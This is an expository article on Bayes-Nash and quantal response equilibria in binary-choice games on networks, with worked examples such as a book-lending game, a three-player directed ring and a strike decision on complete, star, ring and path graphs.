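# Mixed-strategy Bayes-Nash equilibria in games played on networks

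## Games on networks, private information and why an equilibrium exists

In a game on a network, each player's payoff depends on that player's own action and on the actions of a few others, the player's neighbours. The players may be people deciding whether to buy a new product, firms setting prices or students choosing how hard to work. Game theorists represent them as the nodes of a graph, with links showing who affects whom. In most such situations the players also lack information: a firm does not know its rival's costs, and a student does not know how hard a friend finds the work. The standard solution is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every player does as well as possible on average, given what that player knows and the strategies the others use. The strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player may choose among several actions with certain probabilities instead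 of settling on one.

### Neighbours and payoffs

The adjacency matrix A records the links. Its entry $a_{ij}$ equals 1 if j's choice affects i's payoff and 0 if it does not. Row i shows who player i's neighbours are, and its sum is their number, called i's degree. Links can run one way. If a small shop i watches the prices of a supermarket j that ignores the shop, then $a_{ij}=1$ and $a_{ji}=0$. A network in which every link runs both ways is undirected. The overall shape of the network is its topology.

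*Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) gives the example of a book that its owner will lend to friends. Access to the book is worth 1, and buying it costs c, which is between 0 and 1. A buyer's payoff is 1 − c. Someone who doesn't buy gets 1 if at least one friend buys and 0 otherwise. Everyone prefers that a friend buy the book, but would buy it themselves rather than go without.

In this example, a friend's purchase makes buying less attractive to a player, so the actions are strategic substitutes. Under strategic complements, a player gains more from taking the higher action when more neighbours take it. Jackson and Zenou's example is a majority game, in which a person wants to attend a party if more than half of their friends do.

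A player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions, but distant players still matter, because a friend's decision to buy depends on the friend's other friends. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013), in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, describe this as global impact through the propagation of local influences. The restriction to neighbours also makes the game much shorter to write down. With two actions and n players, a full payoff table for one player has $2^n$ entries. If the player has three neighbours, 16 entries are enough, whatever n is.

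### Types and beliefs

Now suppose that friends do not know one another's costs. Whether Ann buys depends on what she thinks Bob's cost is. It also depends on what she thinks Bob thinks her cost is, since that affects whether Bob buys, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, blamed this infinite regress for the slow progress of the theory and proposed a way to avoid it.

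His device is the type, which is everything a player knows privately when choosing, such as a cost, a signal or a set of beliefs about others. A lottery draws all the types at the start. Each player sees only his or her own type, but all players know the lottery's probabilities, which are called the common prior. After seeing type $t_i$, player i updates the prior to a belief $p_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$ about everyone else's type. If tastes run in families, a low cost for Ann makes a low cost for her brother more likely, and her belief takes that into account. The model does not need to specify beliefs about beliefs separately, because they all follow from the same lottery.

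On a network, a player's type can also include their links. In *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), for instance, each player knows their own threshold for acting and number of neighbours, but has only a belief about how both are distributed across the rest of the network.

Not every game satisfies the common prior assumption. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, the last paper of Harsanyi's series, separates "consistent" games, where a single lottery can generate every player's beliefs, from "inconsistent" ones, where no lottery can. The existence of an equilibrium does not depend on this distinction.

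### The equilibrium condition

Let $x_i$ be player i's action, N(i) the set of i's neighbours, and $\sigma_i(x_i \mid t_i)$ the probability that type $t_i$ of player i takes action $x_i$. A mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ specifies a probability distribution over actions for each type. Player i's payoff, $u_i(x_i, x_{N(i)}; t_i)$, depends on i's action, the neighbours' actions and i's own type.

To evaluate an action, the player needs the probability of each combination of neighbours' actions:

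$$\mu_i(x_{N(i)} \mid t_i) = \sum_{t_{N(i)}} p_i(t_{N(i)} \mid t_i) \prod_{j \in N(i)} \sigma_j(x_j \mid t_j)$$

In words: go through every combination of types the neighbours might have, weigh it by how likely type $t_i$ thinks it is, and multiply by the chance that neighbours of those types act in the given way. The expected payoff of an action is then

$$U_i(x_i \mid t_i) = \sum_{x_{N(i)}} \mu_i(x_{N(i)} \mid t_i)\, u_i(x_i, x_{N(i)}; t_i)$$

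The strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every type, $\sigma_i(x_i \mid t_i)$ is positive only for actions with the highest $U_i(x_i \mid t_i)$. A type that mixes must therefore be indifferent among the actions it mixes over. Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, give the same condition for continuous types, with an integral in place of the sum and a single action for each type.

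Players further away do not appear in $U_i$, so they influence player i only by changing what the neighbours do. If the payoff also depended on some unknown fact, such as whether the book is any good, player i's belief would have to cover that fact and the neighbours' actions together. The belief $\mu_i$ contains the neighbours' actual strategies $\sigma_j$, so a player in equilibrium may be unsure of a neighbour's type but is never wrong about what each type would do. This is the demanding condition of consistent expectations.

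The book game illustrates the condition. Let each person's cost c be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, independently of everyone else's. Buying gives a payoff of 1 − c, and not buying gives a payoff equal to the probability that some friend buys, so a person buys if c is below the probability that no friend buys. Suppose first that everyone has two friends and that people buy exactly when their cost is low. The probability that neither friend buys is then 1/4, which is between 0.2 and 0.8, so low-cost people prefer to buy and high-cost people prefer not to. These strategies are therefore a pure-strategy equilibrium.

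If everyone has a third friend, it is no longer an equilibrium for all low-cost people to buy. The chance that no friend buys would fall to 1/8, below 0.2, so even low-cost people would rather wait. But if nobody bought, everyone would want to. When all players use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is therefore mixed. Low-cost people buy with the probability q that makes them indifferent between buying and waiting, so $(1 - q/2)^3 = 0.2$, which gives q of about 0.83. If the players are four people who are all friends with one another, there are also equilibria without mixing, in which three of them buy when their cost is low and the fourth free-rides by never buying.

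### The existence proof

With finitely many players, actions and types, at least one mixed equilibrium always exists. The proof has two steps.

The first is to treat each type as a separate player, an idea Harsanyi credits to Reinhard Selten. If player i has $k_i$ possible types, replace player i by $k_i$ players, one for each type, who all commit to a strategy. A lottery then picks one of them to play the role of i, and does the same for every other role. Those not picked get nothing, so each new player cares only about the cases in which they are picked, and therefore maximises the $U_i(x_i \mid t_i)$ above. Four friends, each with two possible costs, become eight players with no private information. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* similarly shows that the Nash equilibria of the game with a common prior are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the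 original game.

What remains is an ordinary finite game, and Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), had already proved that every such game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A short version of the argument goes as follows. Take any set of mixed strategies σ. For each of the new players, call them k, and each action x, let $g_k(x)$ be the amount k would gain by switching to x for sure, or zero if k would not gain. Then shift probability toward the actions that offer a gain:

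$$\sigma'_k(x) = \frac{\sigma_k(x) + g_k(x)}{1 + \sum_y g_k(y)}$$

The new numbers are again probabilities that sum to 1, and they change continuously with σ. The set of all mixed-strategy profiles is closed, bounded and convex (it has no holes or dents). By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from such a set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, the actions that k uses cannot all have payoffs above k's average, so at least one of them has a gain of zero. The formula divides that action's probability by $1 + \sum_y g_k(y)$, but the probability does not change, so the sum must be zero and k has nothing to gain from any action. The same holds for every other player, so the fixed point is an equilibrium.

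This argument doesn't require the beliefs of different types to come from one lottery, since each type-player can have its own belief. Harsanyi reports Selten's remark that the construction works for inconsistent games too. The argument does need the game to be finite. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, note that Harsanyi's theorem covers only the finite case, and that some games with a continuum of types have no equilibrium of the usual kind.

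### Where the topology comes in

The proof does not use the matrix A, so every finite game on a network has a mixed equilibrium, whether the links are one-way or two-way and the network sparse or complete. The links only determine which arguments of a player's payoff function are irrelevant. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about their own network representation, whose definitions "alter nothing about the underlying game theory". The topology does affect whether there is also a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), how many equilibria there are, and what people do in them.

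For strategic complements, a pure equilibrium exists on every network. Suppose everyone starts at the highest action and each player moves down to his or her best reply. When neighbours lower their actions, lower actions become more attractive, so nobody wants to move back up, and with finitely many actions the process must stop. It stops at the highest equilibrium. The argument also holds with private information because, as Su and Xu report from earlier work by Xavier Vives, complementarity still holds after averaging over types.

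Games with substitutes are harder to analyze, although the book game with a single known cost is one of the easier cases. Jackson and Zenou show that in its pure equilibria, no two buyers are friends and everyone else has a friend who buys. On a star, with one person in the middle and five friends around the edge, either the person in the middle buys alone or all five at the edge buy. If all six are friends with one another, there are six pure equilibria, each with one buyer. Across these equilibria, the total number of books bought is either one or five, even though the payoffs and the number of people are the same.

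Trouble starts when some players want to match and others want to differ. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, study games with actions +1 and −1 and payoff

$$u_i = h_i x_i + x_i \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$$

where $h_i$ is a personal bias, a positive weight $W_{ij}$ means that i wants to match j, and a negative weight means that i wants to differ. They show that a pure equilibrium exists if all the weights are positive. It also exists if the players split into two camps that want to match inside the camp and differ across it, because relabelling the actions of one camp turns every weight positive.

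The third case is the undirected network, where $W_{ij}=W_{ji}$ and the weights can have any sign. Here a single quantity for the whole network, $\sum_i h_i x_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} x_i x_j$, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player switches actions. This quantity has a maximum because there are only finitely many combinations of actions. At the maximum, no single switch can raise it, so no player can gain by switching.

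Directed links remove this common quantity. As a result, a pure equilibrium can fail to exist even when all players want to match, provided that they choose from different sets of actions. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016) found in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* that such games always have a pure equilibrium on an undirected graph but may have none on a directed one.

### Three players on a directed ring

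The smallest ring that shows the problem has three players, where each player $i$ chooses an action $x_i$ of +1 or −1. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player has one neighbour, and the links are one-way. The payoffs are $x_1x_2$ for player 1, $x_2x_3$ for player 2 and $-x_3x_1$ for player 3.

In a pure equilibrium, all three players would have to be satisfied, so $x_1 = x_2$, $x_2 = x_3$ and $x_3 = -x_1$. Together these imply $x_1 = -x_1$, which is impossible, so at least one player always wants to switch. By the same argument, a one-way ring of any length has a pure equilibrium exactly when the number of players who want to differ is even.

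Let $m_i = 2p_i - 1$ be player i's average choice, where $p_i$ is the probability that i chooses +1. Player 1's expected payoff is $x_1 m_2$. If $m_2$ were positive, player 1 would always choose +1, player 3 would choose −1 to differ from player 1, and player 2 would follow player 3 to −1, making $m_2$ negative. A negative $m_2$ leads to a contradiction in the same way, so $m_2 = 0$. Player 2 is willing to mix only if $m_3 = 0$, and player 3 is willing to mix only if $m_1 = 0$. The only equilibrium is therefore for each player to choose +1 and −1 with equal probability.

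The direction of the links causes this. If every link instead runs both ways with the same sign, so that 1 and 2 want to match, 2 and 3 want to match, and 1 and 3 want to differ, then "everyone chooses +1" is an equilibrium. Player 2 gets both wishes. Players 1 and 3 each get one of their two wishes, and would still get only one by switching alone.

If all three players on the one-way ring want to differ from the next, the game is the same one with player 2's actions relabelled. *A bi-convex optimization problem to compute Nash equilibrium in n-player games* (2015) gives the payoffs in this form under the name Jordan's game, after the economist James Jordan. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games*, call it the three-player version of matching pennies, the two-player game in which one side wants to match and the other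 to differ. They also recall that under standard learning rules, play in two-player matching pennies circles around the equilibrium, while in Jordan's game it moves away. People who adjust their play step by step may therefore never reach the equilibrium of Jordan's game, even though it exists and is unique.

### What it means to mix

An older worry about the half-and-half equilibrium is that player 1 has no incentive to choose half and half. If player 2 chooses +1 half the time, player 1 gets zero on average from +1, −1 or any mixture of the two. Player 1 therefore loses nothing by departing from half and half, but the two players' strategies would then no longer form an equilibrium.

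Harsanyi answered this in 1973 with an argument now known as purification. He observed that players never know one another's payoffs exactly, since everyone has small passing likes and dislikes. Suppose that on the ring each player also gets $\delta\theta_i x_i$, where δ is a small positive number and $\theta_i$ is a private shock, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and independently across players. Player 1 now chooses +1 if $m_2 + \delta\theta_1$ is positive. The finite theorem does not apply because the types form a continuum, but a direct calculation shows that the only equilibrium has every average at zero. Each player then chooses +1 if $\theta_i$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. No player randomizes, and each strictly prefers the action taken unless the shock is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The others cannot see the shock, so to them both actions are equally likely.

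The shocks need not be balanced around zero for this to work. Suppose $\theta_i$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, so that a player's private taste favours +1 two thirds of the time. With δ = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities of +1 are about 52.9, 47.9 and 47.2 per cent for players 1, 2 and 3. With δ = 0.01, all three are within 0.3 of a percentage point of one half. As the shocks shrink, a smaller departure from even odds in a neighbour's behaviour is enough to offset a player's private taste, so the equilibrium probabilities move closer to one half. Harsanyi showed more generally that almost any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is the limit of pure equilibria in games with such shocks as the shocks shrink to zero.

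On this reading, a mixed strategy describes the neighbours' uncertainty about a player, who need not randomise. The probabilities in $\mu_i$ are also more plausible, since they can come from ordinary variation in costs and moods. If the shocks stay large enough to affect behaviour instead of vanishing, the equilibrium in choice probabilities is a quantal response equilibrium.

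## Binary choice with private shocks: from expectations to equilibrium

In 2001 the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf published a model of choice under social influence in which the private shocks stay large enough to matter. Each player picks one of two actions, would like to do what others do, and also has reasons that nobody else can see. Everyone influences everyone else equally. In *Ising Game on Graphs*, Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov (2021) extended the game to any network and named it after the Ising model of magnetism, where each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours.

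### The choice probability for given expectations

Take workers who must decide whether to join a strike ($x_i = +1$) or go to work ($x_i = -1$), without seeing what their colleagues will do. Worker i's expected payoff from $x_i$ is

$$\Big(H + J\sum_j a_{ij}\,E_i[x_j]\Big)x_i + \varepsilon_i(x_i)$$

Here H is a bias that all workers share, positive if the strike is attractive in itself. The coupling J is the strength of each neighbour's influence, and $E_i[x_j]$ is the average choice that i expects of neighbour j. The last term is a private shock. Each worker draws one shock for striking and another for working, independently of each other and of everyone else's. All workers know the distribution of the shocks. Leonidov and colleagues also let the bias differ between players and the coupling differ between links, which changes only the subscripts in the argument below.

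Because the payoff is linear in the neighbours' actions, a worker needs to know only each neighbour's expected choice. Correlation between the neighbours' choices does not affect the worker's expected payoff.

Write $h_i$ for the expression in the large brackets. Striking gives $h_i + \varepsilon_i(+1)$ and working gives $-h_i + \varepsilon_i(-1)$, so worker i strikes if

$$\varepsilon_i(-1) - \varepsilon_i(+1) < 2h_i$$

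Let F(z) be the probability that the difference between the two shocks is below z. Then i strikes with probability $p_i = F(2h_i)$, and i's average choice is $m_i = 2F(2h_i) - 1$.

The usual assumption is that each shock follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Economists like it because the difference between two such shocks has a simple formula, the logistic function $F(z) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$. Substituting it gives

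$$m_i = \tanh\Big(\beta\big(H + J\sum_j a_{ij}\,E_i[x_j]\big)\Big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through the origin with slope 1. If β is small, the shocks are large, and workers strike about half the time whatever they expect. If β is large, almost every worker takes the action that $h_i$ favours.

So far the expectations can be anything. Workers may disagree about what colleague j will do, and they may all be wrong.

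### Consistent expectations

Now require every player's expectation of a neighbour to equal that neighbour's actual average, $E_i[x_j] = m_j$. The choice probabilities then have to satisfy

$$m_i = \tanh\Big(\beta\big(H + J\sum_j a_{ij}\,m_j\big)\Big) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

A solution is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced for games in general in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). In their model, players compare expected payoffs, with some error, and assume that others do the same. The equilibrium is a fixed point of this process. Leonidov and colleagues showed that the equilibria Brock and Durlauf had studied are quantal response equilibria.

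An equilibrium exists on every network. The right-hand side of the equation turns a list of averages $(m_1, \dots, m_n)$, each between −1 and +1, into a new list with entries in the same range, and the new list changes continuously with the old one. These lists form an n-dimensional cube, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one list maps to itself, and that list is an equilibrium.

Every such list gives a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Suppose each worker strikes exactly when the difference between the shocks is below $2h_i$, with $h_i$ computed from the list. Workers who follow these rules produce the averages on the list, so their expectations are correct, and each type takes its best action. Conversely, the averages in any Bayes-Nash equilibrium must solve the equation. A continuum of types can prevent an equilibrium from existing in other games, but it doesn't here, because colleague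 j's behavior across all possible shocks affects worker i's choice only through the single number $m_j$.

The proof uses only the continuity of F, not the sign of J, the direction of the links or the logistic formula. Xu (2016), in *Social Interactions in Large Networks*, applies Brouwer's theorem in the same way to friendships that need not be mutual and to any finite number of actions. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) applies it to the expected average choices of several groups. It also offers a second interpretation of the expectations for cases where nobody tries to predict individuals. In this interpretation, people respond to a social norm, the behaviour of a typical member of each group, and consistency requires the norm to be accurate.

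The equation may have more than one solution, but the solution is unique if β|J| times the largest degree is below 1. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so if the averages of i's neighbours each change by at most δ, $m_i$ changes by at most β|J|δ times i's degree. Under the condition, applying the equation to two different lists of averages therefore shrinks the largest difference between them, so they cannot both be solutions. Xu and *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* (2025) use similar arguments to prove uniqueness for games that depend on the average over neighbours rather than the sum. With J divided by the player's degree, Xu's condition for two actions becomes β|J| < 1 for any network.

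### Which of these is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium?

Leonidov (2024), in *Likelihood Equilibria in the Ising Game*, uses the term differently. He writes that the choice probabilities for any given set of expectations already define a "Bayes-Nash competitive equilibrium in mixed strategies". He requires the expectations to be consistent only for the quantal response equilibrium, which is a special case.

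The standard definition of Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires each player's expectations to be consistent with the others' actual strategies. Xu defines the equilibrium this way for the same kind of game, and *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* uses "rational-expectations" and "Bayesian Nash" as synonyms. Leonidov's probabilities for arbitrary expectations are best replies to those expectations but are not, in general, an equilibrium.

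The complete graph, where every worker is linked to every other, illustrates the gap. The coupling per link is J/N, so total influence stays at J as the number of workers N grows. For large N and no bias (H = 0), the average choice is $\tanh(\beta J m^e)$ if all workers expect an average of $m^e$. Suppose βJ = 1.5 and everyone expects an average of 0.2, meaning that 60 per cent will strike. The actual average is tanh(0.3), or 0.29, so nearly 65 per cent strike.

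If workers had chosen their best replies to the actual average of 0.29, about 71 per cent would have gone on strike. Roughly 6 per cent of the workforce therefore went to work although striking would have given them a higher payoff, given what their colleagues did. Only three expected averages, 0, 0.86 and −0.86, lead to choices with the same average as expected.

If workers can hold any expectations, the theory predicts very little. With βJ = 1.5, each worker's average choice can be anywhere between −0.905 and 0.905, depending on what that worker expects. Half the plant could strike because they expect a strike, while the other half works because they expect none.

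Expectations can still differ from actual averages in a genuine Bayes-Nash equilibrium if players hold different priors about the shocks. Two players who agree on a colleague's strategy may then disagree about how often it leads to a strike. Each must still derive the expectation from the colleague's actual strategy, which Leonidov's condition does not require.

### How far reasoning alone goes

Players might reach consistent expectations by reasoning about the game. In *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, Liu and Maccheroni (2021) work out what follows if players are rational, know the distribution of the shocks, believe that the others are rational and know the distribution too, and so on indefinitely. Liu and Maccheroni do not assume that anyone's forecast is correct.

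Their method applies easily to the plant. Even if all workers expected a complete strike, some would have strong private reasons to go to work, and the average could not exceed tanh(1.5), which is 0.905. Every worker can see this, so nobody expects more than 0.905. But then the average cannot exceed tanh(1.5 × 0.905), or 0.876, so nobody expects more than that. The same steps raise the lower bound. The bounds converge to −0.86 and 0.86, so any average in between remains possible, including the 0.29 produced by workers who expected 0.2. If βJ is at most 1, both bounds converge to zero and reasoning alone leads to the equilibrium.

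The bounds may not meet even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose J is negative, so that workers prefer to do the opposite of their colleagues, and βJ = −1.5. The only equilibrium on the complete graph is now zero, but the bounds are still −0.86 and 0.86, because high expectations justify low averages, which in turn justify high ones. Liu and Maccheroni report both convergence and non-convergence in two-player versions of matching pennies. With equal stakes and uniformly distributed shocks, one round of reasoning shows that each action has a probability of at least 9/32, and further rounds raise this bound to one half, the equilibrium value. When they raised one of the payoffs from 1 to 9 and used a different shock distribution, the equilibrium was still unique, but the lower bounds stayed extremely close to zero.

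Consistent expectations must therefore come from some other source, such as experience, which can be limited. In *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026), each player observes the actions of k randomly chosen others, uses this sample to estimate the whole population's behavior, and makes a logistic choice. The estimates are correct on average, though most individual estimates are wrong.

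The strike in the example needs workers who know fairly well how many others will join. With βJ = 1.5 and a sample of one, a worker expects either +1 or −1 and responds with an average of 0.905 or −0.905. If the true average is m, the new average is 0.905m, which is closer to zero, so only an average of zero reproduces itself. A sample of two gives the same result because the two observations in a split sample cancel out. With a sample of three, averages of about ±0.46 also reproduce themselves, but they are well short of the ±0.86 that exact expectations support.

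### The complete graph solved

On the complete graph every worker faces the same average, so the n equations reduce to one:

$$m = \tanh\big(\beta(H + Jm)\big)$$

Physicists know this as the Curie-Weiss equation for a magnet, with β as the inverse of the temperature.

We start with H = 0 and J positive. The right-hand side is a curve through the origin with slope βJ that flattens on either side, and the equilibria are the points where it meets the diagonal. If βJ is at most 1, the curve is flatter than the diagonal everywhere except possibly at the origin, so the only equilibrium is m = 0. If βJ is above 1, the curve starts out steeper than the diagonal and crosses it again on each side, giving three equilibria. The outer two are far from zero even just above the threshold. At βJ = 1.1, three quarters of the workers strike in one and three quarters work in the other.

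The equilibrium at zero then becomes fragile. Suppose workers expected 0.2 and saw 0.29. If they always expect the last average they saw, the average rises to 0.41, then 0.55, and eventually 0.86. Leonidov and colleagues study a smoother version, in which players revise their choices at random moments in response to their neighbours' current choices. On the complete graph, m moves toward the right-hand side of the equation, and zero is unstable once βJ exceeds 1. They note that *Equilibrium concepts for social interaction models* (Blume and Durlauf, 2003) had derived the same law of motion for this graph.

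A bias shifts the curve sideways. Suppose H is positive. There is always an equilibrium in which most workers strike. If βJ is above 1 and the bias is small, there are also two equilibria with negative averages. As H grows these two approach each other, and at a critical bias H* they merge and disappear. At that point the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope there must be 1. The slope of tanh(u) is $1 - \tanh^2(u)$, which gives the condition

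$$\beta J(1 - m^2) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad m^* = -\sqrt{\frac{\beta J - 1}{\beta J}}$$

Putting m* back into the equilibrium equation and solving for H gives the formula of Leonidov and colleagues:

$$\frac{H^*}{J} = \sqrt{\frac{\beta J - 1}{\beta J}} - \frac{1}{\beta J}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{\frac{\beta J - 1}{\beta J}}$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Some values are:

| βJ | Outer equilibria when H = 0 | Critical bias H* |
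|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | none |
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.02 J |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.14 J |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.27 J |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 0.43 J |

At βJ = 1.5 and H = 0.1J, for example, the equilibrium averages are −0.75, −0.32 and 0.91. In the lowest, only about one worker in eight strikes, although the shared bias favours striking, because everyone correctly expects most of the others to work. If the bias rises slowly, the share of strikers in this equilibrium increases to about 21 per cent. Once H passes 0.14J, this equilibrium disappears, and in the only one left about 96 per cent strike. Reversing the small change in bias that caused this jump does not by itself restore the old equilibrium, because the high one exists on both sides of the critical value.

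This case is simple because everyone has the same neighbours. On stars, rings and random networks, the threshold depends on the links, and players in different positions can have different averages.

### How much depends on the shocks

The logistic formula is convenient, but most of the analysis does not depend on it. If the difference between the two shocks has a general distribution F with density f, the curve is $2F(2Jm) - 1$ when H = 0, and its slope at the origin is 4J f(0). Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov (2019), in *Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs*, accordingly place the threshold at 4J f(0) = 1. The density at zero matters because it reflects how many people are close to indifferent, and a small change in expectations can change only their choices.

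For Gumbel shocks f(0) is β/4, which again gives the threshold βJ = 1. If the shocks are normal with standard deviation 1/β, the threshold is βJ = √π/2, or about 0.89. These two values are not directly comparable, because a Gumbel shock with parameter β has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. Measured in standard deviations of a single shock, J has to exceed 0.78 for Gumbel shocks and 0.89 for normal ones. The normal threshold is higher because normal shocks with the same standard deviation are slightly less concentrated around indifference.

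The count of one or three equilibria depends on the density f falling steadily on either side of zero. Suppose instead that the shocks fall into two equally likely, tight clusters because some workers' private reasons are weak and others' are strong. If the distance between the clusters is between J and 2J, the curve has several steps, and the equation has seven solutions when H = 0.

This freedom makes the theory hard to test. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, even under strong restrictions on the shocks, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any finite normal-form game. An outsider who sees one set of choices and knows nothing about the shocks therefore cannot tell whether the theory is right. Suppose that H = 0 and that 60 per cent of the workers who would rather do the opposite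 of their colleagues strike. If the shocks to striking and to working have the same distribution, this cannot be an equilibrium, because a majority on strike would make working more attractive. But if the shocks to striking may be larger on average, some distribution fits the 60 per cent exactly. Leonidov and colleagues therefore assume the same distribution for both actions.

Other researchers avoid the problem by restricting how players respond to payoffs, for instance by requiring that an action become more likely when its expected payoff rises. Liu and Maccheroni distinguish this "regular" quantal response equilibrium from the original "structural" version. In the structural version, each player knows their own shock and chooses the best action. In the regular version, payoffs are fixed and players make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more. Some regular equilibria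 have no structural counterpart. Only the structural version is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a game with private shocks, although the two lead to the same equation when there are two actions and choice is logistic.

### Independent choices and the most likely outcome

In equilibrium a worker's action depends on that worker's own shocks and on averages that are fixed in advance. Since the shocks are independent across workers, the actions are too, and the probability of any combination of actions is a simple product:

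$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\cdots p_n(x_n)$$

Social influence in this game runs through expectations, which are settled before anyone acts. If 93 per cent of the plant is expected to strike and Ann unexpectedly turns up for work, her choice is no evidence of what Bob will do, even if he is her closest friend. In a magnet, by contrast, each atom reacts to the actual state of its neighbours.

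Xu states that choices are independent conditional on the public information, and this condition is necessary. An outsider who does not know H, or does not know which of several equilibria the workers are in, will find that colleagues' choices are correlated when comparing plants. If the shocks are also correlated, for example because a rumour of layoffs has reached part of the workforce, a worker's own shock is evidence about the others' shocks. The expectation $E_i[x_j]$ then varies with i's type, and one average per player is no longer enough to describe the equilibrium.

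The product formula is the starting point for what Leonidov calls likelihood equilibria. He defines them as the combinations of actions with the highest probability, given the expectations. For the complete graph he then groups together all combinations with the same average m and looks for the most likely average. In a large population it is

$$m = \tanh\big(\beta(H + Jm^e)\big)$$

where $m^e$ is the common expectation. Adding consistency, $m = m^e$, gives the quantal response equilibria again.

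Leonidov's formula gives the most likely average action, which in a large population is also the expected average, rather than the most likely combination of actions, which his definition describes. If 100 workers each strike with probability 0.93, the upper equilibrium at βJ = 1.5, the most likely combination is that all 100 strike. This is nearly 70 million times as likely as a combination in which seven particular workers don't strike and the rest do. But there are 16 billion ways to choose the seven, so exactly seven workers not striking is over 200 times as likely as everyone striking.

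Likelihood does not help to choose among the equilibria. Leonidov shows that each equilibrium maximizes the likelihood, but he holds the expectation fixed while varying the average m. At βJ = 1.5, the most likely average is zero if everyone expects zero and 0.86 if everyone expects 0.86. The instability of zero appears only when expectations can change.

### The game without shocks

Both versions of the paper by Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov begin with the game without shocks, where player i's payoff is $(H_i + \sum_j a_{ij}J_{ij}x_j)x_i$. They say that a pure equilibrium need not exist, that the conditions for one are unknown, and that mixed equilibria, to their knowledge, "were not discussed". The last remark needs correcting, because the game is finite and Nash's theorem therefore guarantees a mixed equilibrium on every network, with any biases and couplings. Vanelli and colleagues have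 since given conditions for pure equilibria that cover some cases.

In a mixed equilibrium, player i must choose +1 if $H_i + \sum_j a_{ij}J_{ij}m_j$ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and may mix in any proportion if it is zero. On the complete graph with a bias between 0 and J, a large population has two pure equilibria, everyone on strike and everyone at work, and a mixed one with an average choice of −H/J, at which each worker is indifferent.

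The equation with shocks has a solution for every β, which gives a second proof that a mixed equilibrium exists. Since all the averages stay between −1 and +1, some sequence of solutions with β growing without limit converges to a list of averages $(m_1, \dots, m_n)$. If $H_i + \sum_j a_{ij}J_{ij}m_j$ is positive at the limit, multiplying it by an ever larger β drives the tanh to 1, so $m_i = 1$, which is i's best reply. If it is negative, $m_i = -1$, again the best reply. If it is zero, i is indifferent, so any $m_i$ between −1 and +1 is a best reply. The limit is therefore an equilibrium of the game without shocks. On the one-way ring where two players want to match the next and the third wants to differ, the equation's only solution is zero for every β, so the limit is the half-and-half equilibrium.

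Not every equilibrium of the game without shocks can arise in this way. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that with logistic choice the limits form a subset of the Nash equilibria. On the complete graph with H equal to J, for example, everyone going to work is an equilibrium because each worker is indifferent. But shocks of any size make some workers strike, which tips the rest toward striking, and the only equilibrium then has a positive average.

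McKelvey and Palfrey also found that logistic choice selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game. In the strike game with a bias H between 0 and J, the path of equilibria starts at β = 0, where half the workers strike. As the shocks become smaller, the average along this path stays positive and tends to +1. With H = 0, the path splits into three branches at βJ = 1, and the payoffs don't favour striking over not striking.

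## The same choice on stars, rings, paths and random networks

On networks other than the complete graph, the equations for the workers' averages $m_i$ generally do not reduce to a single equation, so they must all hold at once. Ioannides (2006), in *Topologies of social interactions*, extended Brock and Durlauf's model to arbitrary networks and examined the star, the ring and the path in detail. His players form consistent expectations about their neighbours. Konno and Ioannides (2018) confirm this in *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, where they contrast such players with ones who see what their neighbours do. Leonidov and colleagues wrote the star and ring equations for any distribution of shocks and showed that Ioannides's equilibria are also quantal response equilibria.

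In a star, one worker, say a union organiser, talks to everyone else, and the others talk only to the organiser. Let $m_c$ be the organiser's average choice and $m_e$ that of each of the other N − 1 workers. With logistic choice,

$$m_c = \tanh\big(\beta(H + J(N-1)m_e)\big), \qquad m_e = \tanh\big(\beta(H + Jm_c)\big)$$

On a ring, each worker stands between two others:

$$m_i = \tanh\big(\beta(H + J(m_{i-1} + m_{i+1}))\big)$$

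A path is a ring with one link missing. The workers in the middle follow the ring equation. The two at the ends each have only one neighbour, so $m_1 = \tanh(\beta(H + Jm_2))$, and likewise at the other end.

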